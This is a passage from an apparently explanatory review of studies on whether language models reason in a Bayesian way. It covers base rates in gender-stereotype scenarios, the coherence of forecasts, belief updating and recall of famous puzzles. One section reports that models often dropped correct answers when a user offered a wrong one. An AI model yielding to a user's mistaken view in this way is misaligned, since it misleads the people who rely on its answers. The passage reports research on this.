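Answers also depended on whether the question about likelihoods came first or last. These are the averages:

| | Prior, likelihoods first | Prior, likelihoods last | Final answer, likelihoods first | Final answer, likelihoods last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 67% | 77% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 72% | 94% | 97% |
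| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 58% | 100% | 97% |

When Claude had already written that no nurses perform surgery, it gave a final answer of 100% in all 210 sessions. When it had not yet estimated the likelihoods, its median answer was 95% for the man and 99% for the woman. Claude apparently applied the zero once it had written it, as Bayes' rule requires. GPT-4o, by contrast, was slightly less certain after writing its zeros. The comparison for GPT-4o is slightly confounded because the model refused to estimate the likelihoods when that question came first, so Vitali and Banaji added a sentence telling it not to worry about sources and to give its best guess.

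In Vitali and Banaji's study, order moved people's average final answer by 10 points and each model's by about 3. Yet the reported effect size was largest for Claude (0.74), followed by GPT-4o (0.54) and people (0.33). This effect size measures how consistently the answers in one order exceed those in the other, regardless of how large the difference is. The models' answers varied so little that even a small shift produced a large effect size.

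Claude's prior is a better example of instability. Its median was 71% when the likelihoods came first and 50% when the prior did, so the overall median of 67% describes neither group well. Claude may have defaulted to even odds between a man and a woman unless statistics about their jobs had already come up.

### Pilots and flight attendants

Vitali and Banaji repeated the task with a scenario about a pilot and a flight attendant. They ran 840 sessions per model and compared the results with those of 348 people. The new evidence was that the man (or the woman) had communicated with air traffic control during a flight.

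| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median prior that the man is the pilot | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Respondents or sessions that put flight attendants at exactly 0% | 24% | 99.0% | 95.6% |
| Man communicated: mean final answer | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Woman communicated: mean final answer | 68% | 92% | 95% |

The models again mostly gave a likelihood of zero that a flight attendant would speak to air traffic control, but this time their final answers were clearly lower for the woman. If that likelihood is zero, both answers should be 100%, whatever the base rate. The base rate was evidently still affecting the models' final answers.

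Claude's typical answers make sense if its zero was a rounded number. Its median prior for the woman was 5% and its median final answer was 95%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 361. Applying the same ratio to the man gives more than 99.9%, and Claude's median answer for him was 100%. If every pilot speaks to air traffic control, a ratio of 361 means that about 0.3% of flight attendants do, which rounds to 0 in whole percentages. The zeros are therefore compatible with a graded belief, although the medians combine sessions with different question orders and so do not prove that any single session was coherent.

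The models also stayed closer to their own references than individual people did. Going by the reported effect sizes, the standard deviation of people's errors was about 14 points when the man had communicated and 28 when the woman had, while the models' was never more than about 9. People's errors partly cancel out when averaged, so the group looks more Bayesian than most of its members were.

Question order had a clearer effect on the models in this scenario. When the likelihoods came first, GPT-4o's median prior was 95% instead of 80%, and both models' median final answers were 100% instead of 95%. People's medians were the same in either order. Vitali and Banaji conclude that only the models depended on context. This is true for the pilot scenario, but in the doctor scenario people's final answers moved by 10 points.

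### Does the zero show rigidity?

Vitali and Banaji argue that the models adopted an absolute rule that nurses do not perform surgery, whereas people reasoned in degrees. This rule is not strictly true, since some nurses carry out surgical procedures such as removing skin cancers, as Cao and colleagues point out. But the true share of nurses who do this is almost certainly much closer to 0% than to people's average estimate of 16%. Some of the variation in people's answers probably comes from error, or from counting assisting at an operation as performing one.

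The models' estimates for doctors are also hard to reconcile with categorical thinking. A respondent who simply assumed that doctors operate and nurses do not would put doctors at 100%. GPT-4o's median was 34% for male doctors and 20% for female doctors, and Claude's were 25% and 19%. Both models' estimates apparently reflect that most doctors are not surgeons and that fewer women than men are surgeons.

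Both scenarios also use nearly conclusive evidence, so the pilots do not show whether the models would write zero when an intermediate figure was clearly right. The original experiment had two other versions, in which the man or woman had performed CPR or given a sponge bath. Vitali and Banaji left these out because surgery was the most diagnostic behaviour. CPR would have been a better test of rigidity, since doctors and nurses both perform it and a likelihood of zero for either would be plainly wrong.

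The only evidence for a rule is the models' numerical answers, because the answer template left no room for working and the study collected no reasoning traces. GPT-4o has no reasoning mode, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't use one by default. The data can't distinguish a model that treats surgery by a nurse as impossible from one that assigns it a very small probability and rounds down. Both models are also old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the Claude version from February 2025. Newer models are better at calculating with stated likelihoods, but that doesn't tell us which likelihoods they would supply.

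A careful respondent would have written 0.1% or "less than 1%" instead of zero. But the zero is weak evidence that the models cannot reason in degrees of probability, especially since they gave graded answers to every other question in the task.

### What uniform answers show

The other reason for calling the models rigid is that they gave nearly the same answers every time. Vitali and Banaji write that "a valid world model should capture distributions", including uncertainty and the full range of human diversity. They think the models' uniformity is a sign of mode collapse, where a model's answers concentrate on one response even when others are reasonable. This matters in practice because, if hospitals differ in what they allow nurses to do, a model that always gives the same confident figure may mislead anyone who relies on it.

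However, uncertainty within an answer is different from variation between answers. A forecaster who looks at the same weather map ten times and says "70% chance of rain" each time is consistent but still uncertain. GPT-4o's priors were also consistent, clustering around 73% with a standard deviation of only 4 to 6 points, but a prior of 73% still expresses considerable uncertainty. The nurse likelihood of 0% would express complete certainty even if GPT-4o had given it only once. The other 400 or so zeros show that the answer was typical of the model.

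Other studies have found that models give uniform answers on many tasks unrelated to Bayes' rule. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, measured how much answers to the same question varied when models ran at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38%, Gemma 4's 14% and Claude Opus's 10%. Some of these models still matched people's average answers reasonably well. Because the range is so wide, we can't assume that all language models give equally uniform answers.

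Models often give similar responses even when a request is reworded. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on several versions of each of 30 open-ended requests, collecting 20 responses per model to every version, and the responses stayed fairly similar across wordings. Raising the temperature may not add variety either. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model's ratings barely changed at temperatures from 0 to 2. If a model gives almost all its probability to one answer, random sampling will keep returning that answer.

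Some researchers try to restore human variety to a model's answers by giving it a description of a person to imitate. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) tested how much variety repeated runs add when the description stays the same. GPT-5-mini's answers had only 12% of the variance that remained among real people after accounting for the same description. The figure ranged from 4.5% to 31.5% across questions.

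More variation doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared base models, which have had only the main phase of training, with models further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models varied less than people did. The base models' answers were less stable, but many more of them were invalid, and the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from them.

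A model may also represent a range of answers that repeated sampling does not reveal. *CogGym* therefore asked models to write out the distribution of answers they expected from people. Vitali and Banaji acknowledge that special prompting can elicit more variety, but did not try it.

### Judging Person X

In the second half of the study, Vitali and Banaji asked the models to judge someone else's reasoning. They told the models that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked whether the man was less likely, equally likely or more likely to be a doctor. They then introduced "Person X", who says the man is more likely, and had the models rate this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness.

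The models did this in separate sessions and also straight after the pilot task and some unrelated trivia. Other sessions replaced surgery with carving up a pig, putting out a fire or pouring concrete, and asked about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. The table shows the share of respondents who chose "equally likely", followed by the average rating of Person X:

| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
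|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, on its own | 93%, 2.28 | 100%, 1.81 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Surgery, after the pilot task | 79%, 3.29 | 100%, 2.15 | 100%, 1.01 |
| Carving up a pig | 64%, 3.48 | 96%, 2.85 | 100%, 1.06 |
| Putting out a fire | 60%, 3.54 | 100%, 2.50 | 39%, 2.39 |
| Pouring concrete | 59%, 3.82 | 56%, 3.58 | 99%, 1.54 |

In another test, respondents received 30 cents and could share it with Person X. For the models the money was imaginary. Claude gave nothing in all 210 sessions where Person X favoured the man, and 15 cents in all 210 where Person X treated the sexes equally. People gave an average of 3.9 cents in the first case and 9.8 in the second. GPT-4o gave about 14 and 15 cents, so its low ratings made almost no difference to what it shared.

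Models tend to use less of a rating scale than people do. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) measured this with an "effective number" of categories, which is 6 if a respondent uses all six points of a scale equally and 1 if they always choose the same point. For American personas, the average was 2.8 for models and 4.9 for people. This may help explain why Claude chose 1 so consistently, but not why it chose the bottom of the scale. When Person X treated the sexes equally, Claude gave 7 on every item in every session.

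Vitali and Banaji predicted that Claude would be harsher than GPT-4o because Anthropic trains it on a set of written principles. Claude was harsher in most of the tests, though not significantly so for firefighters. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the principles were responsible.

### Is it hypocrisy?

Vitali and Banaji call the result "Bayesian hypocrisy", because the models use base rates themselves and then condemn Person X for doing the same. The charge holds only if Person X is right about the surgeons, which, as Cao and colleagues explain, requires that most doctors are men and that some people who perform surgery are not doctors. GPT-4o and Claude almost always denied the second condition when asked about nurses. If only doctors perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certain to be doctors, so "equally likely" is the Bayesian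 answer and Person X is wrong.

The models' own estimates for surgeons are consistent with this. GPT-4o's median final answer was 95% whether the man or the woman had operated, and Claude's was 100% for both. So on surgery, the models did not do what they criticised Person X for. That criticism applies more to people. Only about a third of the people in the doctor and nurse experiment said no nurses perform surgery, yet 93% of another group said the two surgeons were equally likely to be doctors. Unless the groups had very different beliefs about nurses, most people's answers did not follow from their own likelihoods.

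Vitali and Banaji consider a different objection, that the models condemned Person X because they inferred prejudice. They reply that the motive doesn't matter, because in the sessions that began with the pilot task, the same model had just made the kind of judgment it went on to condemn. But each of those sessions gave evidence about only the man or only the woman, so the gap of 4 to 6 points between the sexes appears only across sessions. Within a session, the model at most rated the man as more likely to be the pilot before any evidence arrived. That belief about who becomes a pilot does not imply that a man and a woman who have both spoken to air traffic control differ in their chances of being one.

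The gap between sessions is still an inconsistency, since the models' own zeros imply that there should be no gap. The zeros also don't fully explain why the ratings were so harsh. A nurse likelihood of zero makes Person X's statement false, which justifies a low rating for accuracy but doesn't make the statement extremely unjust. And if the zero was a rounded 0.1%, Person X was right by a little under one percentage point, so the lowest rating for accuracy was undeserved too.

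The best evidence that something other than probability influenced the models comes from the other three occupations. A likelihood of zero would make no sense for these, since cooks also carve up pigs and plenty of people who aren't firefighters have put out a fire. As most people in these occupations are men, the man should be more likely to belong to them, unless men outside the occupation also do these things much more often than women. Vitali and Banaji did not ask for likelihoods here, so there is no exact reference for the models' answers. But it is hard to think of likelihoods that would explain either model's pattern. Claude nearly always chose "equally likely" for butchers and construction workers but did so only 39% of the time for firefighters, while GPT-4o always chose it for firefighters but only 56% of the time for construction workers. The models' ratings of Person X also depended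 on whether the prompt mentioned the man or the woman first, and the size of this effect varied by occupation. People's ratings showed no such effect.

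## Do a model's probability judgments agree with one another?

Recent models' probability judgments mostly agree with one another when the earlier answers are still in the conversation, but they often contradict each other when researchers ask related questions in separate chats.

Researchers can find such a contradiction without knowing an event's true probability. If a model gives a 35% chance that China will blockade Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it won't, at least one figure is wrong, because the two should sum to 100%. Researchers can therefore test models on questions about the future, or on any question without an agreed answer. Vitali and Banaji used the same idea when they compared each final answer about the doctor and the nurse with the respondent's own estimates.

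Statisticians call a set of probabilities coherent if they could all belong to a single probability distribution. Bayesian reasoning requires coherence, because someone who assigns probabilities of 35% to a blockade and 88% to no blockade has no single prior to update. But coherence is not enough, because a forecaster who says 30% for rain and 70% for no rain both before and after seeing black clouds is coherent but has learned nothing from the clouds.

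Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) give the example of assigning a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails. They also cite a proof that for any incoherent set of judgments, some coherent set is closer to the truth.

### A bet that loses whatever happens

The classic argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose that either A or B will happen, but not both, and someone gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. This person should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if B happens. Buying both costs $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the buyer loses 10 cents whatever happens.

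Probabilities that sum to less than 1 can also lead to a guaranteed loss. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.4, when exactly one of them must happen, should be willing to sell the tickets for 90 cents in total, and will then have to pay out $1. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. Such a set exists exactly when the probabilities break one of the basic rules of probability.

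Software increasingly acts on the probabilities that language models give. Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that if a model's answers are incoherent, what the software does may depend on whether the question was phrased positively or negatively.

### Forecasts in separate chats

Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They took questions about politics, economics and technology from a public forecasting benchmark and built ten scenarios for each of three rules:

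- An event and its opposite must have probabilities that sum to 100%.
- A more demanding event can't be more likely than a less demanding one that it includes.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

In one scenario for the second rule, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Someone with these beliefs should be willing to sell a $1 ticket on the first event for 60 cents and buy one on the second for 80 cents:

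| Share of Donbass controlled | Ticket bought pays | Ticket sold costs | Result, including the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70% | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 |
| 70% to under 75% | $0 | $1 | −$1.20 |
| 75% or more | $1 | $1 | −$0.20 |

When each question had its own chat, contradictions appeared in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came one after another in a single chat, the rate fell sharply for all three models. Gemini's answers contradicted each other in three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma's in one.

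These rates measure how often the models contradicted themselves, not by how much. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a failure, so Gemini's 50% for a Democratic victory in 2028 and 55% for any other result counted the same as its 35% and 88% for Taiwan. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some small contradictions may be random variation. A few of the paired descriptions also differ in meaning. Qwen gave a 70% chance that courts would "block" some postal voting restrictions and a 60% chance that they would "strike down" the restrictions. This counted as a contradiction, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

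### Missing beliefs or missing memory?

Filbry and colleagues think the models know the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that connects one chat with another. The results from single chats support the claim that models know the rules. When a model's 35% estimate for a blockade is already in the chat, the model can subtract it from 100% to get the probability of no blockade. But this requires only subtraction, so it doesn't show that 35% was ever the model's settled view.

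Lack of memory also can't be the whole explanation. A model's weights are the same in every chat, so if they produced one stable probability for a blockade, the two answers would agree even without memory of the earlier chat.

Random variation doesn't fully explain the contradictions either. Li and colleagues asked models separate questions about 160 short texts, each of which had exactly one of three labels. For instance, they asked whether the label was "neutral", and separately whether it was not. They tested Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode off, and Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 100% by 6.4 points on average, about five times what its variation between identical requests would produce.

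Qwen missed by 12.2 points when it stated its probabilities, and by 29.3 points when Li and colleagues read them from the model's probabilities for the next word. With the second method, Qwen gave "no" the higher probability for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. That method involves no random choice of answer, so the wording of the question evidently changed the estimate.

Even within one conversation, models seem to depend on what is written down to stay consistent. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which a model secretly picks a target and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The models had trouble sticking to a target they had not written down, and the target implied by their answers shifted between turns.

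*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that are not fully consistent, so inconsistent probability judgments don't prove that a model has no beliefs. The paper suggests checking whether stated beliefs account for actions. In its medical diagnosis tasks, the models' actions reflected some information missing from their stated probabilities, but only a little for the strongest models. The evidence fits a model that makes a new estimate for each question, based partly on the wording, and keeps its estimates consistent only when they are in its context.

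### From human-like errors to GPT-5

People's judgments are often incoherent too, and early models made similar errors. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and of combinations of the two. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero. One example is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

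When people judge the probabilities, sums like this one, with more plus signs than minus signs, tend to be above zero, while sums with equal numbers of each are close to zero. All four models showed the same pattern, though larger models had smaller errors.

Answers that are too close to 50% would explain this. If the three probabilities should be 40%, 20% and 60%, and a respondent moves each one a fifth of the way towards 50%, the answers are 42%, 26% and 58%. Adding the first two and subtracting the third then gives 10 points instead of zero. When as many probabilities are subtracted as added, the distortions cancel out. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that both people and models combine a rough estimate with a prior centred on 50%.

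GPT-5 did much better than people in a more recent comparison. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used answers that 553 Americans had given shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person made 78 judgments about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win certain states, such as Ohio, Missouri and Michigan. The researchers ran one session per person with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 at its default reasoning effort. The prompt gave the person's age, sex, education and state, and told the model to answer intuitively, as if the result were unknown.

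The test covered complements (Trump or Biden winning the same state), conjunctions (Trump winning both Ohio and Missouri) and disjunctions (Trump winning at least one of them). A conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts, and a disjunction can't be less likely than either. An error is "double" if the answer breaks the rule for both parts.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, both candidates in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
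| Average error, all four combinations for two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |
| Conjunctions with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunctions with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those errors that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |

The probabilities of the four combinations (Trump wins both states, Biden wins both, or they win one each in either order) should sum to 100%. People's answers missed that total by 125 points on average. Someone who answered 50% to all four would have a total of 200%, an error of only 100 points.

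GPT-5 put Trump 84 points ahead of Biden in Montana and 39 points behind him in Michigan, so it wasn't avoiding errors by giving noncommittal answers. Knowing the real result doesn't explain its performance either, because the error rates were even lower in the 100 sessions that asked about unnamed candidates in 2028, at 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions.

Memory probably explains part of it. GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers, a limit that Imannezhad and colleagues chose to resemble human working memory. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5 had access to its figure for Trump in Ohio when it gave one for Biden in Ohio. Its near-perfect complements are therefore comparable to Filbry and colleagues' results from single chats. But by the eighth question about a combination of states, all six of those answers were no longer available. GPT-5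 then had to estimate the probability that Trump would win both Ohio and Missouri without access to its answers about either state. It made errors on this kind of comparison. Imannezhad and colleagues expected the length of the memory to matter little, but they did not vary it.

Many of GPT-5's errors were also small. Its answers imply that it gave Trump about a 91% chance of winning Missouri and a 68% chance of winning Ohio. His chance of winning both could reasonably be close to 68% but no higher, so an answer of 69% would count as an error.

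GPT-5's error rates for conjunctions and disjunctions were almost perfectly correlated across sessions (0.97), while people's were unrelated (0.03). Imannezhad and colleagues see a resemblance to an early "quantum" model of human judgment, in which the order of considering events matters, though they acknowledge that the low error rates may have produced the correlation. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5 gives each event and its complement probabilities that add up to 100%, so every conjunction error comes with a disjunction error of the same size. For example, if it gives Trump a 68% chance of winning Ohio but a 70% chance of winning both Ohio and Missouri, it would give Biden a 32% chance of winning Ohio but only a 30% chance of winning at least one of the two states.

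### Does the posterior follow from the model's own prior?

All these tests compare judgments made with the same information. To test updating, researchers can measure a model's prior, likelihoods and posterior separately and check whether they are consistent with Bayes' theorem. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this with base models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*

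They read the probabilities from the models' predictions of text. For the prior, they compared how likely a model was to continue "My favourite author is" with "Jane Austen" or with "William Shakespeare". For the posterior, they put the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" in front. For the likelihoods, they named the author first and measured the probability of "social observers". If c₁ and c₂ are the authors and x is the evidence, then

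expected update = log [P(x | c₁) ÷ P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) ÷ P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) ÷ P(c₂)]

The expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the actual change in the log odds. Under Bayes' rule they are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them across 6,460 combinations of classes, evidence and context.

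The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and it rose strongly with model size. However, a correlation doesn't measure whether updates are the right size. Someone who starts from even odds and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 should reach 94%, but if they multiply the odds by only 4, they reach 80%. A respondent who always halved the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in this way would still have a perfect coefficient of 1.

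The models updated too little, with their log odds moving by only 0.30 to 0.48 points on average for every point of expected update. This looks like conservatism, but may partly come from the measurements. The probability of the exact words "social observers" depends on much besides the author, and noise in the expected updates would lower these figures even if the models updated correctly. Imran and colleagues leave the cause open. Their results also may not apply to today's chatbots, which are far larger and have had further training.

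Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure how far a model's update deviates from the Bayesian one, which they call the "information processing gap". They compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to use a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

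This is possible because the gap measures how well a model's answers agree with its own prior and likelihoods. The economist Arnold Zellner showed in 1988 that, on his measure, only Bayes' rule processes information without loss. But as *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains, his measure concerns agreement with the prior and likelihood, not closeness to the truth. If a model's likelihoods are wrong, applying Bayes' rule exactly can give a wrong posterior. In the doctor and nurse problem, for example, GPT-4o gave nurses a likelihood of zero, which implies a posterior of 100%, but its inconsistent answer of 95% was more sensible. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are faulty, so a model with a smaller gap is not necessarily a better adviser.

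### "As Bayesian as their beliefs allow"

Researchers can also check a model's choices against beliefs it doesn't write out. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this with two versions of Gemma 2 9B that Qiu and colleagues had trained for flight booking, one on the Bayesian Assistant's answers and the other on the correct answers. Neither version wrote out beliefs about the traveller, so the researchers used probes, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the Assistant's beliefs about the traveller's preferences from both versions, but more accurately from the Assistant-trained one.

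A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test for this, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to resemble a strong belief, for example that the traveller wants a low price. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and only then. The Assistant-trained version passed 77% of the time, while the answer-trained version passed 52%, close to chance. Giving the answer-trained version beliefs from the Assistant-trained version raised its score only to 61%, so it also seems to make poorer use of good beliefs.

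The phrase "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" comes from a further comparison. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the beliefs that the probes had recovered and used the Bayesian Assistant's exact formula to choose a flight. The figures show how often each choice matched the Assistant's own:

| Gemma 2 9B | Model's own choice | Exact choice from the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Assistant's answers | 84% | 86% |
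| Trained on correct answers | 69% | 78% |

The Assistant-trained model chose almost as well as an exact calculation from its own beliefs. Most of its remaining disagreement with the Assistant therefore seems to come from inaccurate beliefs rather than from failing to use them. The answer-trained model's recommendations did not fully use the information it had about the traveller.

This conclusion depends on how well the probes work. If they miss part of what the model believes, the exact calculation starts from worse beliefs than the model has, and 86% is too low a ceiling. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be noisy because the beliefs are spread across many layers and words. The researchers describe the Assistant-trained model as only partly meeting their standard for a Bayesian decision maker.

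The model also doesn't seem to update mainly by turning each posterior into the next prior. Its agreement with the Assistant fell from 84% to 56% when the researchers restricted its internal connections so that it had to carry a belief forward from round to round, but only to 68% when it could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at once.

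## Do models solve the problem or recall a familiar one?

Language models tested up to mid-2026 often gave the answer to a famous puzzle when asked a different question that looked like it. The best evidence comes from riddles and logic puzzles. There is less evidence for probability problems, and much of it comes from a single set of 20 questions.

A statistician who has seen the mammogram problem before will remember its solution. Remembering is a fault only if the solver still uses the old solution when it doesn't fit. GPT-3.5 made this mistake in 2023, when it still gave the published answer after researchers had taken the numbers out of the problem.

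### What a change to the problem can reveal

Reworded and altered problems separate calculation from recall in different ways. Take the mammogram problem, its factory version, and the altered version in which the 10% describes women who test positive. A model that calculates and a model that recalls should answer as follows:

| | Original | Reworded | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates | 7.5% | 7.5% | 90% |
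| Recalls the answer from the wording | 7.5% | may fail | 7.5% |

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the same logic to math problems that models sometimes answer correctly without writing out any steps.

Rewording a problem is a weaker test than altering it. A model can pass by recognising the old problem under the new story, or fail because the new story is harder to follow. When the problem is altered, a model that relies on recall should give the old answer, which is now wrong. A model that answers 7.5% to the altered mammogram problem has almost certainly answered the old question, whereas an answer of 60% shows only that it made some mistake.

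The model may still be unable to solve the altered problem in any wording. To check, a researcher can also give the altered problem a new story. If the model solves that version but not the one in the famous wording, the resemblance to the famous problem probably misled it. Wholly invented material, such as the protein worlds, avoids memorised answers, but it can't show what a model does when a memorised answer is available and wrong.

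### Twenty counterintuitive probability problems

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave models 50 standard exercises from an Italian university textbook and 20 counterintuitive problems in which the obvious shortcut leads to a wrong answer. They tested eight models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4. Each model ran both with reasoning at medium effort and without reasoning, which made 16 configurations, and each configuration answered every problem four times.

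Average accuracy was 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. Nine configurations scored above 0.99 on the standard set, but the best score on the counterintuitive set was 0.84, by ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking.

The 20 problems appear with their solutions in *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026). Several of them depend on Bayes' rule. In one, buses arrive at random, every ten minutes on average, and there is a 1% chance of a strike on any given day. Someone has waited an hour without seeing a bus, and the task is to find how much longer they should expect to wait. An hour with no bus is certain during a strike and has a probability of about 0.25% otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is about 400. This raises the odds of a strike from 1:99 to about 4:1, or a probability of about 80%. The expected further wait is about 696 minutes,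 because the next bus will probably come tomorrow.

Another item is the taxicab problem with a new story and new numbers. A basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones, and a blindfolded man who can tell the colours apart by touch 85% of the time says his apple is green. The chance he is right is 17/44, or 39%.

Avena and colleagues also tested models on well-known paradoxes and on disguised versions with the same structure. For example, they turned a puzzle about an absent-minded airline passenger into one about an untrained dog that enters a random kennel. The models solved the well-known versions almost perfectly, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses when the groups are combined. Performance on the disguised versions was more than 20% lower on average. Most of the worst-performing configurations lacked a reasoning mode.

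The result is consistent with recall, but rewording doesn't always cause errors. The strongest models of 2024 solved a reworded taxicab problem 96% of the time. That problem needs only one application of Bayes' rule, which textbooks explain repeatedly. A model may be able to apply a familiar method to a new story but still depend on recall for a one-off paradox.

In a further experiment, Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to the prompt as the user's own opinion, which shouldn't affect the model's answer because the problem is the same. Relative to the earlier scores, accuracy fell by 11% when the user gave only a number, by 7% when the researchers wrote a faulty justification for it, and by 34% when the justification was a wrong solution that another model had produced. Every configuration lost some accuracy, and a reasoning mode gave no clear protection. These errors show that many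 of the correct solutions were easy to overturn, although they don't come from recalling a famous puzzle.

### How much the 20 problems can show

The two sets differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, and some of the counterintuitive problems need long calculations, so the difference between 0.96 and 0.59 is not a measure of recall. With only 20 items, each is worth five percentage points of the score. Avena and colleagues did not test people, but untrained people would probably score much lower than 0.59, because few can solve the standard word problems.

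The comparison between famous and disguised versions is closer to a test of recall, but the disguise can make a problem harder. One disguised problem resembles a well-known puzzle about a boy born on a Tuesday. Two coins from a till with 3 new coins among 12 fall on the ground, and someone says that at least one of them is new and shows heads. The solver must first work out how likely it is that none, one or both of the coins are new. Avena and colleagues left one disguised problem out of the comparison because it took more effort than the original, but smaller differences in effort may remain.

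A few of the stronger models recognized some of the disguised puzzles and named the originals, so they could still use what they remembered. The fall of over 20% may therefore also understate how much the models rely on recall. Avena and colleagues treat these scores as relative indicators, not exact measures of reasoning ability.

A few problems have more than one defensible answer. In one, a thief takes two plants at random from a greenhouse with 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia. The official probability that both are petunias is 1/2, which assumes that Bob saw one of the two plants at random. If Bob knew only that at least one was a petunia, the probability would be 1/3. The text fits the first reading better, but a model that answers 1/3 may have calculated correctly from the second.

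The results support the claim that a high score on textbook exercises is a poor guide to how a model will do on problems with a misleading appearance. Avena and colleagues go further and conclude that current models are "not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners", which is too strong for a model that scored 0.84 on deliberately misleading problems.

### An altered Monty Hall problem

One of the 20 problems reverses the famous answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door that doesn't hide it and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. The contestant should switch, because the first choice is right only a third of the time, so the other closed door has the car two thirds of the time.

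In the altered version, there is a car behind one door and a sheep behind each of the others. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a fortune for its return, so the contestant wants this "golden sheep" rather than the car. The contestant can recognise it, but the host doesn't know that it is special. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the other two that has a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both do. The contestant sees that it is an ordinary sheep.

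The evidence is that the host shows the ordinary sheep. If the contestant has picked the golden sheep, the other doors hide the ordinary sheep and the car, so the host must show the ordinary sheep. If the contestant has picked the car, the host chooses between the two sheep and shows the ordinary one half the time. If the contestant has picked the ordinary sheep, the host can't show it.

| Behind the chosen door | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
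|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives the posteriors. The contestant should keep the door, which hides the golden sheep with probability 2/3. Several models gave the familiar advice to switch, which is wrong here. Avena and colleagues do not report how many.

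Only the contestant's goal has really changed. The other closed door still hides the car two thirds of the time, but the contestant no longer wants the car. Someone could therefore remember the classic result, notice the new goal and answer correctly without using Bayes' rule. This makes a correct answer weak evidence of calculation. The answer "switch" suggests that the model recalled the usual advice without checking whether it suited the new goal.

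### Riddles with the trick taken out

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind of mistake and included people as well as models. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the answer no longer depended on a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on a Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

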